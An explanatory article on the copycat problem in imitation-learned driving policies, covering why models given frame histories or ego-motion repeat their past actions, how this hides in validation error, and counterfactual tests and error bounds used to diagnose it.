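# The copycat problem in driving models that see several frames

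## Learning to drive from recorded demonstrations

The copycat problem is a fault in driving systems that learn by imitation. Engineers record a competent driver, then train a neural network to produce the driver's actions from the car's camera images. If the network receives several recent images instead of one, it can score well by continuing the car's recent motion, regardless of traffic lights and other cars. This looks like skill when the network is tested on recordings, but on the road it can leave a car standing at a green light. Researchers have described the fault since the mid-2000s, and the inputs that make it possible are common in 2026 driving models.

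### Behavioral cloning

The network in such a system is called a policy, and it maps what the car observes to what the car does next. The car that the policy controls is called the ego vehicle, and the driver whose recorded actions the policy learns to imitate is called the expert.

The expert may be a person or a program. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (NIPS 2005), LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a 50-centimetre radio-controlled truck on recordings of a human operator, who wore video goggles and steered with a joystick while a PC stored the camera images and the steering angle 15 times a second. In CARLA100, a 100-hour dataset from the urban driving simulator CARLA, the expert is a scripted controller with access to the simulator's internal state (Wen, Lin and colleagues, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, 2021). A policy that learns from camera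 images alone does not have this access.

Behavioral cloning is the plainest way to learn from these recordings. It goes back at least to ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a converted Chevy van from a human driver's reactions in the late 1980s. The method treats driving as ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded observation as input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the expert's action, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training then searches for the parameters that minimise the mean squared error over all $N$ recorded moments:

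$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl(\pi_\theta(o_t)-a_t\bigr)^2$$

If the expert pressed the throttle to 0.6 and the policy outputs 0.5, that moment adds the squared difference, 0.01, to the sum. Every moment has the same weight, whether the car was cruising along an empty road or braking for a child. The formula doesn't include collisions or whether the car reaches its destination. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to let a half-trained network drive a car.

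The action $a_t$ that a policy outputs is usually either the controls themselves (steering angle, throttle and brake) or a planned trajectory, a list of waypoints $(x_i, y_i)$ that the car should reach at fixed future times. If the policy outputs a trajectory, a conventional controller works out the steering and pedal commands to follow it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes both forms, along with less direct ones such as written instructions.

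### Why one frame is not enough

A single camera frame does not show how fast anything is moving. A car 30 metres ahead may be pulling away or slowing down, and the two images can be almost identical although the right responses are opposite. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a frame from a forward-facing camera omits the speeds of the vehicles ahead and does not show vehicles alongside. The frame also omits the ego vehicle's own speed and a pedestrian who stepped behind a parked van half a second earlier.

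This condition is called partial observability, meaning that the observation determines only part of the state of the world. It sets a lower bound on the error of any single-frame policy. If the expert braked at 0.8 in half of the cases that look alike and not at all in the other half, the output with the lowest squared error is 0.4, which is wrong in both halves.

The usual cure is to give the policy an observation history, the current frame together with a fixed number $H$ of earlier ones:

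$$\tilde{o}_t=[\,o_{t-H},\dots,o_{t-1},o_t\,]$$

The policy then computes $\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t)$, and the loss is unchanged. In their CARLA experiments, Wen and colleagues set $H$ to 6 and stacked the images into one input. The policy can now infer speed. For example, if the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 30 metres to 29 in a tenth of a second, the ego vehicle is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The hidden pedestrian is still visible in an earlier frame. Past frames also make distance easier to estimate. *S4-Driver* (2025) adds them at half-second intervals to make up for the weak depth cues in camera images, and reports better motion planning as a result.

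A history of frames also shows the ego vehicle's own motion. Kerbs and buildings stand still, so how they shift between frames depends on how fast the ego vehicle is travelling and turning. In a recording, the expert is driving, so the frames that show what the traffic is doing also show what the expert has just been doing.

Engineers can also supply this motion directly, as numbers. Ego status is the car's own measured motion, and Hu and colleagues list speed, acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate (how quickly the car is rotating) among its usual components. Some models receive only the present values, while others receive a series of past positions and headings, often called egomotion history. Ego status is useful because stopping distance, for example, depends on speed. But it also gives a policy information about the car's motion even when the earlier camera frames are removed and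 only one is left. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) criticizes conventional designs for giving the part of the network that plans the path direct access to ego status, which lets it bypass most of the work of understanding the scene.

### What current models receive

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) describes most end-to-end driving policies as relying on only a few seconds of sensor input. An end-to-end policy is a single trained system that goes from raw sensor data to a driving plan.

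NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), a model with 34 billion parameters, takes egomotion history and, by default, four frames from each of six cameras. It outputs 64 waypoints for the next 6.4 seconds. Its predecessor, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), also took past multi-camera images and past egomotion. Tesla's window may be much longer. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who heads the company's AI team, used a working figure of 30 seconds of video, plus speed and other motion data. By that estimate, the network must reduce about two billion input tokens to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration. Elluswamy warned of spurious correlations between inputs and outputs.

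Waymo publishes less detail about the system on its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists "ADV history" among the inputs, presumably the autonomous vehicle's past motion. According to Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, the company's research model EMMA receives historical ego status as text.

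Academic models also take past images and data about the car's own motion, but in smaller amounts. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the inputs of several planners as run on its own dataset. UniAD and DMAD take two past frames plus velocity, acceleration, yaw rate and heading, while Epona takes ten frames and eleven positions of the ego vehicle. *ExploreVLA* (2026) combines past front-camera images with ego status. The model in *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) takes about two seconds of images and compresses the car's recent trajectory into a single token.

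These inputs make copying possible but do not show that it happens. Several of the systems also learn from sources other than recordings. Waymo trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties for what the car does, and Alpamayo-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation.

### Two ways to test a policy

In open-loop evaluation, the tester feeds recorded observations to the policy and compares its output with what the expert did. The policy never controls the car. If it plans a point one metre to the left of where the expert's car actually was a second later, the tester records an error of one metre, but the next image still comes from the recording, with the car still in the middle of its lane.

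In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives the car, either in a simulator or on a road. If a mistake puts the car one metre to the left, the next image shows the street from there. The policy must then act on a view that its own error produced and that the expert may never have recorded. This is an instance of covariate shift.

The two tests can differ even in what the model receives. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) gave its driving model the true previous waypoints during the open-loop test, and attributes part of the model's advantage there to this privileged signal. In the closed-loop test, the model had to use its own earlier predictions instead. Some benchmarks fall between the two tests. NAVSIM-v2, for example, first scores plans on real recorded observations and then, as Yeon and colleagues explain, on synthetic observations under controlled perturbations.

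The standard open-loop measure is L2 error, the straight-line distance in metres between the predicted and the recorded position of the ego vehicle at a given future time:

$$\mathrm{L2}=\sqrt{(\hat{x}-x)^2+(\hat{y}-y)^2}$$

Here $(\hat{x},\hat{y})$ is the predicted position and $(x,y)$ is the recorded one. Testers average this error over many recordings, and often over several future times.

Success rate is used in closed-loop testing and is the share of test drives that the policy completes correctly. Collision rate is used in both closed-loop and open-loop testing but is defined differently in each. In closed loop, it is the number of actual collisions per kilometre or per drive. In open loop, it is the share of planned trajectories that would have hit something at its recorded position, assuming that other road users would have moved exactly as they did.

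None of these numbers is much use alone. A parked car, for example, can have a collision rate of zero, but its success rate is also zero. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, acting 20 times a second instead of 10 raised route completion from 82.1 to 94.0 percent but worsened the infraction score from 0.45 to 0.37, because the car drove farther and had more chances to commit infractions. The composite driving score hardly changed.

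Open-loop error can also make a policy look worse than it is. LeCun and colleagues' network disagreed with the human operator about whether to go left, straight or right on 35.8 percent of the test frames, but the robot drove much better than that figure suggests. It may be fine to pass a rock on either side, and a turn that starts slightly early counts as an error even if it still avoids the rock. LeCun and colleagues preferred to evaluate the robot with actual runs over representative ground.

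### Lower error, worse driving

Since a history contains everything in the current frame and more, one would expect it to improve a policy or at worst to do nothing. The 2005 paper gave a reason to expect the opposite. (Its conference listing puts the authors in another order, as Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005), and later work often cites it as Muller et al., 2006.)

The truck's network processed each frame separately, with no memory. LeCun and colleagues considered using several frames, because the robot's movement makes nearby obstacles easier to pick out. They decided against it because the human operator steered smoothly, with long stable stretches, which made the current rate of turn an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. Successive frames show the rate of turn, so a network given several frames would learn to output whatever turn was already under way. When it drove, they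 wrote, "The robot would simply turn in circles."

This reasoning appeared a year earlier in Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the final report on the same robot to the US defence research agency DARPA. The team had planned to feed the network two consecutive frames but dropped the idea because, according to the report, with more than one frame a good approximation of the desired output "is hidden in the input".

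*End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) credits LeCun and colleagues as the first to observe and report the effect, but "observe" is too strong. The 2004 report and the 2005 paper contain a well-argued prediction of the effect but no results for a multi-frame network.

In 2021, Wen and colleagues wrote that "seemingly paradoxical results" had been reported for more than 15 years. They cited half a dozen papers in which behavioral cloning drove worse with a history than with a single frame. In each pairing, the policy with the history had the lower imitation loss on both the training data and validation recordings.

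Wen and colleagues stressed in 2020 that a policy given more frames fits held-out demonstrations better but performs worse in the environment. This rules out overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and makes more errors on new recordings. They traced the effect to a copycat policy, one whose output depends mainly on its own recent actions. They also found that copying can harm policies that benefit from a history, since some policies drive better with a history than without one, and better still when training discourages copying.

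## What a copycat policy is and when training produces one

Consider a car waiting at a red light, the case that Wen and colleagues used in 2020 to explain copying. Suppose the driver has only two actions, brake (0) and throttle (1). The expert brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates, so the recorded actions are a run of zeros followed by a run of ones:

$$0,\,0,\,0,\,\dots,\,0,\,1,\,1,\,\dots,\,1$$

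A policy that ignores the light and repeats the expert's previous action matches the expert on every frame except the one where the expert stops braking and starts to move. When the policy itself drives, the previous action is its own, so once it has braked at the light, it keeps braking and the car never moves again.

Most copycat policies use some information about the road, but they rely much more on their own recent actions or motion. The problem can occur when the car is moving as well as when it is stopped. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a moving car. The expert brakes at once, while the copycat brakes late or not at all.

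### The two conditions

Wen and colleagues proposed that copying arises when two conditions hold together. The expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, so that the last action is a good guess at the next. The policy must also be able to recover the expert's past actions from the frames it receives.

Driving easily meets the condition on correlation. Chuang and colleagues measured how much the expert's controls changed between successive steps in CARLA100, with steering and acceleration each on a scale from −1 to 1. The squared change was below 0.001 (a change of about 0.03 in one control) in 68.8 percent of steps. It was at least 0.1 (about 0.3 in one control) in only 9.0 percent.

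Engineers usually leave past actions out of the input, but the model can infer them from the car's motion between frames. If two successive frames at a traffic light are identical, the car has not moved, and the expert must have been braking. If the stop line is closer in the later frame, the car is rolling. In the two-action example, comparing the frames is enough to determine the past action.

Graded controls take a little more work. Suppose the background shows that the car advanced 1.00 metre in one tenth of a second and 1.02 metres in the next. Its speed rose from 10.0 to 10.2 metres per second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which largely gives away the throttle. (This takes three frames, or two frames and a speed reading.) Steering shows up as rotation. For a car that is not skidding, with wheelbase $L$, speed $v$ and yaw rate $\omega$, the steering angle $\delta$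 follows from

$$\tan\delta=\frac{L\,\omega}{v}$$

Training can give a network internal features that vary with the result of this calculation, so the network does not have to carry it out.

Wen and colleagues checked that this happens. They trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on joint positions from two successive moments, without giving it any past actions. They then used a second, small network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action. The mean squared error was 0.00038, compared with 0.00500, 13 times as large, when predicting from the current action alone. The policy's features therefore contained a good deal of information about the previous action that the current action did not.

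### When copying has the lower error

The fact that a policy can copy does not explain why training would lead it to do so. In 2021, Wen and colleagues investigated this by comparing the training errors of two candidate policies.

One candidate is the best possible copycat, a function $\psi$ that receives only the expert's past actions and no images:

$$\psi^{*}=\arg\min_{\psi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\bigl(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\bigr)^2$$

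This function fails at changepoints, the moments when the expert's action does not follow from the preceding ones. Let $\varepsilon_{CP}$ be the share of frames that are changepoints. For simplicity, assume the copycat's squared error is 1 at every changepoint and 0 everywhere else. Its mean squared error is then $\varepsilon_{CP}$.

The other candidate is the policy that drives best among all those the network can represent. Write its parameters as $\theta^{R*}$. Its error on the recordings is usually above zero, since the demonstrations contain noise and the network may be unable to reproduce the expert exactly. Driving well and matching the expert frame by frame are also different goals. Training therefore prefers the copycat whenever

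$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta^{R*})>\varepsilon_{CP}$$

In words, copying wins when changepoints are rarer than the best driver's error is large.

One minute of driving at ten frames a second gives 600 frames. If the car pulls away from a light, brakes for the next one and pulls away again, there are 3 changepoints. The copycat is wrong by 1 at each, so its mean squared error is 3/600, or 0.005. A policy that watches the lights and the traffic might handle all three changepoints correctly but be wrong by 1 on 2 percent of the frames, perhaps because it presses the throttle slightly earlier than the expert did. Its error would be 0.02, four times the copycat's. Mean squared error therefore favours the copycat, even though the copycat would still be at the first light and a passenger might not notice the other policy's 12 wrong frames.

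The perceiving policy can have a higher error than the copycat without making any large mistakes. If its output is off by 0.1 on every frame, its error is 0.01, twice the copycat's. A higher frame rate lowers the copycat's error further. At twenty frames a second, the same minute has 1,200 frames and the same 3 changepoints, so the copycat's error falls to 0.0025. The perceiving policy's error does not fall comparably if it still errs on 2 percent of frames.

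Wen and colleagues describe the argument as "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". It assumes that training can easily find the copycat and that there is enough data to rule out overfitting. Its larger weakness is that it compares only two policies, when a third might both drive better than the copycat and fit the recordings more closely. In the 600-frame example, a policy that repeats its last action except when a light changes would have zero error and drive perfectly well.

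Their own experiments produced a policy of this kind. In a version of the CARLA task where the policy did not receive the car's speed, ordinary training on observation histories ended with a training error of 0.02172. When they gave changepoints extra weight in training, the unweighted error fell to 0.01671 and the policy drove better. Ordinary training minimizes this same unweighted error, so it had stopped at a worse solution than the one reached with weighting.

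Wen and colleagues were surprised by this and suggested that the optimiser had got stuck on a shortcut. The example with 600 frames makes that plausible. Once a policy has learned to copy, only 0.005 of error remains to be removed, all of it on 3 frames, so training does little to teach it what a traffic light means. When the policy did receive the speed, the results fitted the inequality better, since the extra weight on changepoints raised the training error from 1.549 to 1.742 hundredths while the driving improved. The inequality is a good guide to what encourages copying, but copying can also appear when the inequality does not hold.

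### Predictable actions

If a policy copies its past actions, its next action should be easy to predict from its last few. To measure this, Wen and colleagues recorded a policy's actions and trained a small network to predict each one from the previous nine. In Hopper, one of six simulated robot tasks they tested, the prediction error was 0.00860 for the expert's actions and 0.00107 for the cloned policy's, so the clone was much more predictable. The same was true in the other five tasks. Across all six, the more predictable the clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform.

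The 2021 paper by Wen and colleagues builds on the same idea. They define the action prediction error of a single recorded frame as the squared error of the best copycat at that moment:

$$\mathrm{APE}_t=\bigl(\psi^{*}(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\bigr)^2$$

A high copycat error marks a likely changepoint. A whole policy can be described by letting it drive, fitting a new copycat to its actions and averaging the copycat's error. In CARLA, this average was 0.01602 for the expert and 0.00966 for the policy cloned from histories. It fell to 0.00741 when the policy had no speed reading and could infer its motion only from the frames.

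One figure here is striking. The 1.602 hundredths is the error of a predictor that sees no images at all. On held-out recordings, a policy that received one camera frame and the car's speed had an error of 1.464 hundredths, which is only slightly better. (The two figures may weight steering and pedals differently, so the comparison is rough.)

Predictability is a symptom of copying but does not define it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is indirect, and later work on robot arms shows that it can fail to track the underlying problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides the error in predicting the expert's actions by the error in predicting the policy's, so a ratio above 1 means the policy is more predictable than the expert. Older policies, trained by regression to output a single best action, scored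 above 1. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, scored far below 1.

A policy that performs worse with a history than without one is not necessarily a copycat. The diffusion policies also got worse when Torne and colleagues gave them a longer history, but their actions had too little connection with their previous actions, which is the opposite of copying.

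### Errors concentrated at changepoints

A copycat's errors on recordings should also be very low on ordinary frames and high at changepoints. An overall average hides this because most frames are ordinary, so Wen and colleagues reported the two kinds of frame separately for CARLA. The figures below are mean squared errors on held-out recordings, in units of 0.01. The changepoints are the 10% of frames with the highest action prediction error.

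| What the policy received | Ordinary frames | Changepoints | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, with speed | 1.157 | 4.222 | 1.464 |
| History, with speed | 1.016 | 4.808 | 1.395 |
| One frame, without speed | 4.316 | 11.059 | 4.989 |
| History, without speed | 1.441 | 7.588 | 2.055 |

With speed supplied, adding the history lowered the error on ordinary frames by 12 percent but raised it at changepoints by 14 percent. Ordinary frames are so numerous that the average error still fell slightly, so the policy with the history had the lower error even though it drove worse.

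Without speed as an input, adding a history lowers both ordinary and changepoint errors, but this doesn't show that the policy has stopped copying. The single-frame policy is a very weak comparison here because it can't tell how fast it is going, so almost any information about motion will help it. The history still helped much less at changepoints, where it mattered most. Changepoint errors were 2.6 times as large as ordinary errors for the single-frame policy and 5.3 times as large for the policy with a history. With speed supplied, the ratio rose from 3.6 to 4.7. The ratio is therefore more informative than whether the changepoint error rises or falls, at least in these experiments.

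### Cases that test the definition

Good driving on an empty, straight road is easy to mistake for copying. The scripted expert in CARLA100 holds a constant 35 kilometres an hour on straights, according to *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). Continuing at 35 is correct when the road is empty, so a copycat and an attentive policy will produce the same output there, and no measurement of that output can separate them. A long stretch of repeated actions is therefore not evidence against a policy. The two policies differ in what they would have done if a stationary lorry had been in the lane.

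A good driver's actions should depend on past motion. A car travelling at 15 metres per second cannot be doing 5 a tenth of a second later, and passengers dislike abrupt changes of speed even when they are physically possible. Designers sometimes build this preference into training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) uses a reinforcement learning reward that penalises abrupt changes in acceleration or turning. A policy trained this way will be predictable from its past actions, perhaps more so than a human driver. Dependence on past motion becomes a fault when it makes the policy respond less to the scene. A policy that sees a red light early and slows down gently is not a copycat.

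A policy that sees only one frame is the hardest case for a definition based on frame histories. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies whose inputs were a single image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Some of these cars stopped and did not start again. They called this the inertia problem and attributed it to the make-up of the training data. When the expert's car is stationary, it nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. A 30-second wait at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second, gives about 300 frames at zero speed, and the expert presses the throttle in perhaps one of them. The policy learns to associate low speed with no throttle. This is a form of causal confusion, because the expert was waiting for the light and the low speed was only a result of that. In their tests, Codevilla and colleagues counted a failed drive as a case of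 inertia if the car had applied no throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

A policy that sees only the current frame and the car's speed is not given its previous action, so it would not count as a copycat under a strict definition, on which a copycat repeats its previous action. In 2020 Wen and colleagues wrote that cloning from a single observation does not suffer from the copycat problem, because the policy cannot infer its previous action. This holds for their robots, whose observations left out velocity, but not for a car with a speedometer reading. From a speed of zero, a policy can infer that the car has just been stationary, and it needs no other information to keep the car stopped. By 2021 Wen and colleagues were describing the inertia problem as a special case of the copycat problem.

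That broader reading is better, and current usage has moved toward it. Zhou and colleagues apply the term to planners that extrapolate from the ego vehicle's initial state, whatever form that information takes. A definition tied to one input would also exclude policies that copy a different one. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) withheld the last command from a drone policy that had been copying it, and the retrained policy copied the measured velocity instead.

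### A counterfactual criterion

These cases all depend on what the policy would have done in a different scene. This suggests judging a policy by whether its output changes when the car's past motion stays the same but the scene changes in a way that calls for a different action.

Write the policy as $\pi(s,m)$, where $m$ is the car's past motion and $s$ is everything else it observes. Let $s'$ be an altered scene in which a competent driver with the same past motion would act differently. The response to the scene is

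$$\Delta_{\text{scene}}=\lVert\pi(s',m)-\pi(s,m)\rVert$$

A second quantity, $\Delta_{\text{motion}}=\lVert\pi(s,m')-\pi(s,m)\rVert$, measures how much the policy's output changes when the past motion changes from $m$ to $m'$ in the same scene. A copycat has a small $\Delta_{\text{scene}}$ and a large $\Delta_{\text{motion}}$.

The criterion also gives sensible results in awkward cases. On the empty road, the tester adds the lorry. The comfortable driver passes because it starts to slow for a red light, however gently. For the car with the inertia problem, the tester turns the light green while keeping the speed at zero, and the policy fails if its output doesn't change. The test is the same whether the policy gets information about its motion from six frames, a speed reading or its last command.

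Lee measured both responses on the drone, which had learned by behavioral cloning to fly through simulated forests. Its inputs included a camera image with depth, a goal, its velocity and its last command. In recorded expert frames, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. The correct commands for two such frames typically differed by 1.13 metres per second. Replacing the last command moved the output by 0.85 metres per second and brought it close to the correct command for the other frame. Replacing the image or the goal moved the output by 0.01 metres per second. On held-out recordings the policy's typical error was only 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions.

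Few driving models let a tester change the scene while keeping the car's motion fixed, because a history of camera frames shows both in the same pixels. The procedure is simple if the planner uses one image. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes replacing the front-camera image, keeping the past state and the intended route fixed, and running the planner again. With several frames, a tester who wants to remove a lorry must edit it out of every frame and leave the movement of the kerbs and buildings intact.

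Chuang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the scene and changing the apparent motion. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output would have kept it moving, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be stationary. In 40.88 percent of cases the policy trained on histories switched to stopping, although nothing in these scenes required it. Stopping would have been wrong even if the car really had been stationary, because a stationary car with a clear road ahead should set off.

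A weak response to the scene does not prove that a policy is copying. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased a pedestrian from real camera frames, held the input speed fixed and reran six published driving policies. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path, so seeing the pedestrian should have changed the plan. It produced a clear move away in only 15 of those cases, or 1.9 percent. The policies were plainly not responding to pedestrians as a driver should, but it is less clear what they were responding to, since a plan that ignores a pedestrian might follow either the car's past speed or the lane. The set-up was also somewhat artificial, because the recorded car was stationary in most scenes and Yang and colleagues had entered the speed themselves in 734 of the 787 cases.

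The same experiment shows why a test must alter the scene in a way that calls for a different action. When Yang and colleagues darkened the images to look like night, the plans of all six policies moved further than when the pedestrian disappeared. All six would have passed a test that checked only whether the output changes when the pixels change.

Having a motion history doesn't necessarily make a model a copycat either. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked the cameras of four models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. The planned trajectories moved by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, so the models were not simply continuing their past motion. Two of the four, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, were also among the six policies in the pedestrian experiment, where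 they barely responded to the hazard. A model can evidently use its cameras, perhaps to follow the road, and still plan as if a pedestrian were not there.

A policy can copy to different degrees in different situations. After Lee retrained the drone with corrections on flights it had partly flown itself, swapping the image on the expert's frames still changed the output by only 0.02 metres per second. On frames from the retrained policy's own flights, the typical change was 0.17 metres per second, and in a tenth of cases it was at least 1.41. The policy had learned to use the image in some of the situations its own flying produced, but it still copied on the expert's frames.

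## Why a policy that scores well on recordings fails when it drives

In a recording, the previous action is always the expert's. If the expert was braking a tenth of a second ago for a red light or a queue of traffic, the reason to brake usually still holds. A policy that repeats the previous action therefore benefits from the expert's judgement of the scene without interpreting the scene itself.

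When the policy drives, the previous action is its own and reflects only its own judgement. Each action makes the car move or stay put, and the next frames and speed reading show the result. The policy responds by repeating the action, which creates a feedback loop.

### A worked example

An invented policy shows how the loop works. Let 0 stand for braking and 1 for throttle. Write $a_{t-1}$ for the previous action and $i_t$ for the action that the current image calls for. The policy applies the throttle if

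$$0.6\,a_{t-1}+0.4\,i_t>0.5$$

and otherwise brakes. It always reads the traffic light correctly, and the image has 40 percent of the weight. The table follows it through a light that turns green.

| Frame | Image calls for | Expert's previous action | Sum on the recording | Policy's own previous action | Sum when driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last red frame | 0 | 0 | 0 (brake) | 0 | 0 (brake) |
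| First green frame | 1 | 0 | 0.4 (brake) | 0 | 0.4 (brake) |
| Second green frame | 1 | 1 | 1.0 (throttle) | 0 | 0.4 (brake) |
| Third green frame | 1 | 1 | 1.0 (throttle) | 0 | 0.4 (brake) |

On the recording, the policy is wrong only once. The expert pulls away anyway, so the previous action in the next frame is 1 and the policy is right again. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, which is still 0, so the sum stays at 0.4 and the car never moves.

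Braking fails in the same way. Suppose the car is moving with the throttle on and comes up behind a slow car, so the image indicates a throttle of 0. The sum is 0.6, and the policy keeps accelerating. On the recording this is again one wrong frame, because the expert brakes and the next sum is 0. When the policy drives, the sum stays at 0.6 until the car hits something. Wen and colleagues show such a drive in CARLA, where a policy cloned from histories ran into a slow-moving car. A policy they trained with extra weight on changepoints slowed down in time.

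If the weight on the previous action is above 0.5, the image can never change the action, so a policy with a weight of 0.51 behaves exactly like one that ignores the image. A real network does not apply one fixed weight, and it may get stuck in some scenes and not in others.

The car stays stuck because the policy can output only two actions. If it used the sum as the throttle setting, its outputs after the light changed would be 0.4, 0.64, 0.78 and so on, passing 0.9 on the fifth frame. At ten frames a second, the car would be about half a second late. This difference is one reason copying sometimes delays a response and sometimes prevents it. Real cars have thresholds too. A light touch on the throttle may not move a car standing on a slope, and the next frames will then show a stationary car.

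### How errors compound

A competent expert's recordings rarely show a car standing at a light that has been green for five seconds, but the stuck policy receives this input continually. This mismatch, called covariate shift, affects every cloned policy, whether or not it copies. For example, a car that has drifted toward the kerb makes more errors on the unfamiliar views and may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Consider a drive of $T$ steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's chance of choosing a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations in the expert's own drives. Then

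$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from counting the steps that remain after the first mistake. If that mistake comes at step $t$, there are $T-t+1$ steps left, including the current one, and in the worst case the policy gets all of them wrong. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected damage is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

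If they cluster at the start of the drive, it can approach $T^2\varepsilon$.

A one-minute drive at ten frames a second has 600 steps. Suppose the light turns green at frame 301. The invented policy makes one error on the recording, so $\varepsilon$ is 1/600, but it is wrong on 300 frames when it drives. The bound allows 600 errors, so it places no restriction on a 600-step drive.

The bound describes a worst case, but one that can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that closely resembles copying. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item and errs with probability $\varepsilon$, but in use it receives its own last prediction, and a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it.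 The expected number of wrong predictions is then

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

Over 600 steps, with an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to about 126, compared with 0.6 when the previous item is always correct.

Ross and colleagues also give a bound for error measured in the situations the policy itself reaches. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate there, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small for a slightly late turn, but for a collision it can be as large as the number of time steps left in the drive.

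### Why validation data do not reveal the fault

Engineers normally check a trained network on data that they kept out of training. For a driving policy, these are more recordings of the expert, so the check estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{expert}}}\bigl[\ell(\pi,s)\bigr]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\bigl[\ell(\pi,s)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the error in situation $s$, and $d_{\text{expert}}$ and $d_\pi$ describe how often the expert and the policy get into each situation. A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the first quantity and no information about how far it is from the second. Recordings from another town or in heavy rain can reveal other weaknesses, but the previous action in them is still the expert's.

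Wen and colleagues let each policy drive in CARLA and computed the mean squared error between its actions and what the expert would have done at each moment of the drive. The error was 0.11 for the policy cloned from histories and 0.07 for the policy trained with extra weight on changepoints. On held-out recordings, the changepoint-weighted policy had a slightly higher error than the other.

When the policies received no speed reading, the gap on their own drives was wider, with errors of 0.40 and 0.16.

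This measurement needs an expert that can output an action in any situation. CARLA's scripted expert still outputs sensible actions when the car has been standing at a green light for a minute. A trained network used as the expert might be unreliable there, because the situation is so unlike its training data. A recording of a human driver doesn't show what the driver would have done in situations they never met.

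### Causal confusion

Researchers agree that these policies fail once their own actions affect their inputs, but disagree about why. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argue that the policy mistakes an effect of the expert's behaviour for its cause.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. One network is trained on the whole view, including the dashboard, and another on the same view with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. The first learns to brake when the indicator is on, but on the road the indicator lights up only once the car is braking, so nothing triggers the network to start. The second has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well despite having less information.

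De Haan and colleagues describe this with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects:

$$(X_{t-1},A_{t-1})\;\rightarrow\;X_t\;\rightarrow\;A_t$$

Here $X_t$ is everything the policy observes at time $t$, and $A_t$ is the expert's action. Only some parts of $X_t$ influence the expert. A moment ago the expert braked for a pedestrian, and the braking lit the indicator. The pedestrian is still there, so the expert keeps braking. The indicator and the current braking occur together because both depend on the previous state and action, which de Haan and colleagues call a confounder. Switching the indicator on by hand would not make the expert brake.

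To test the idea, the researchers added the previous action to the observations in MountainCar (a small control problem), Hopper and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. They trained comparison policies on the same demonstrations with the same network design, but without showing them the previous action.

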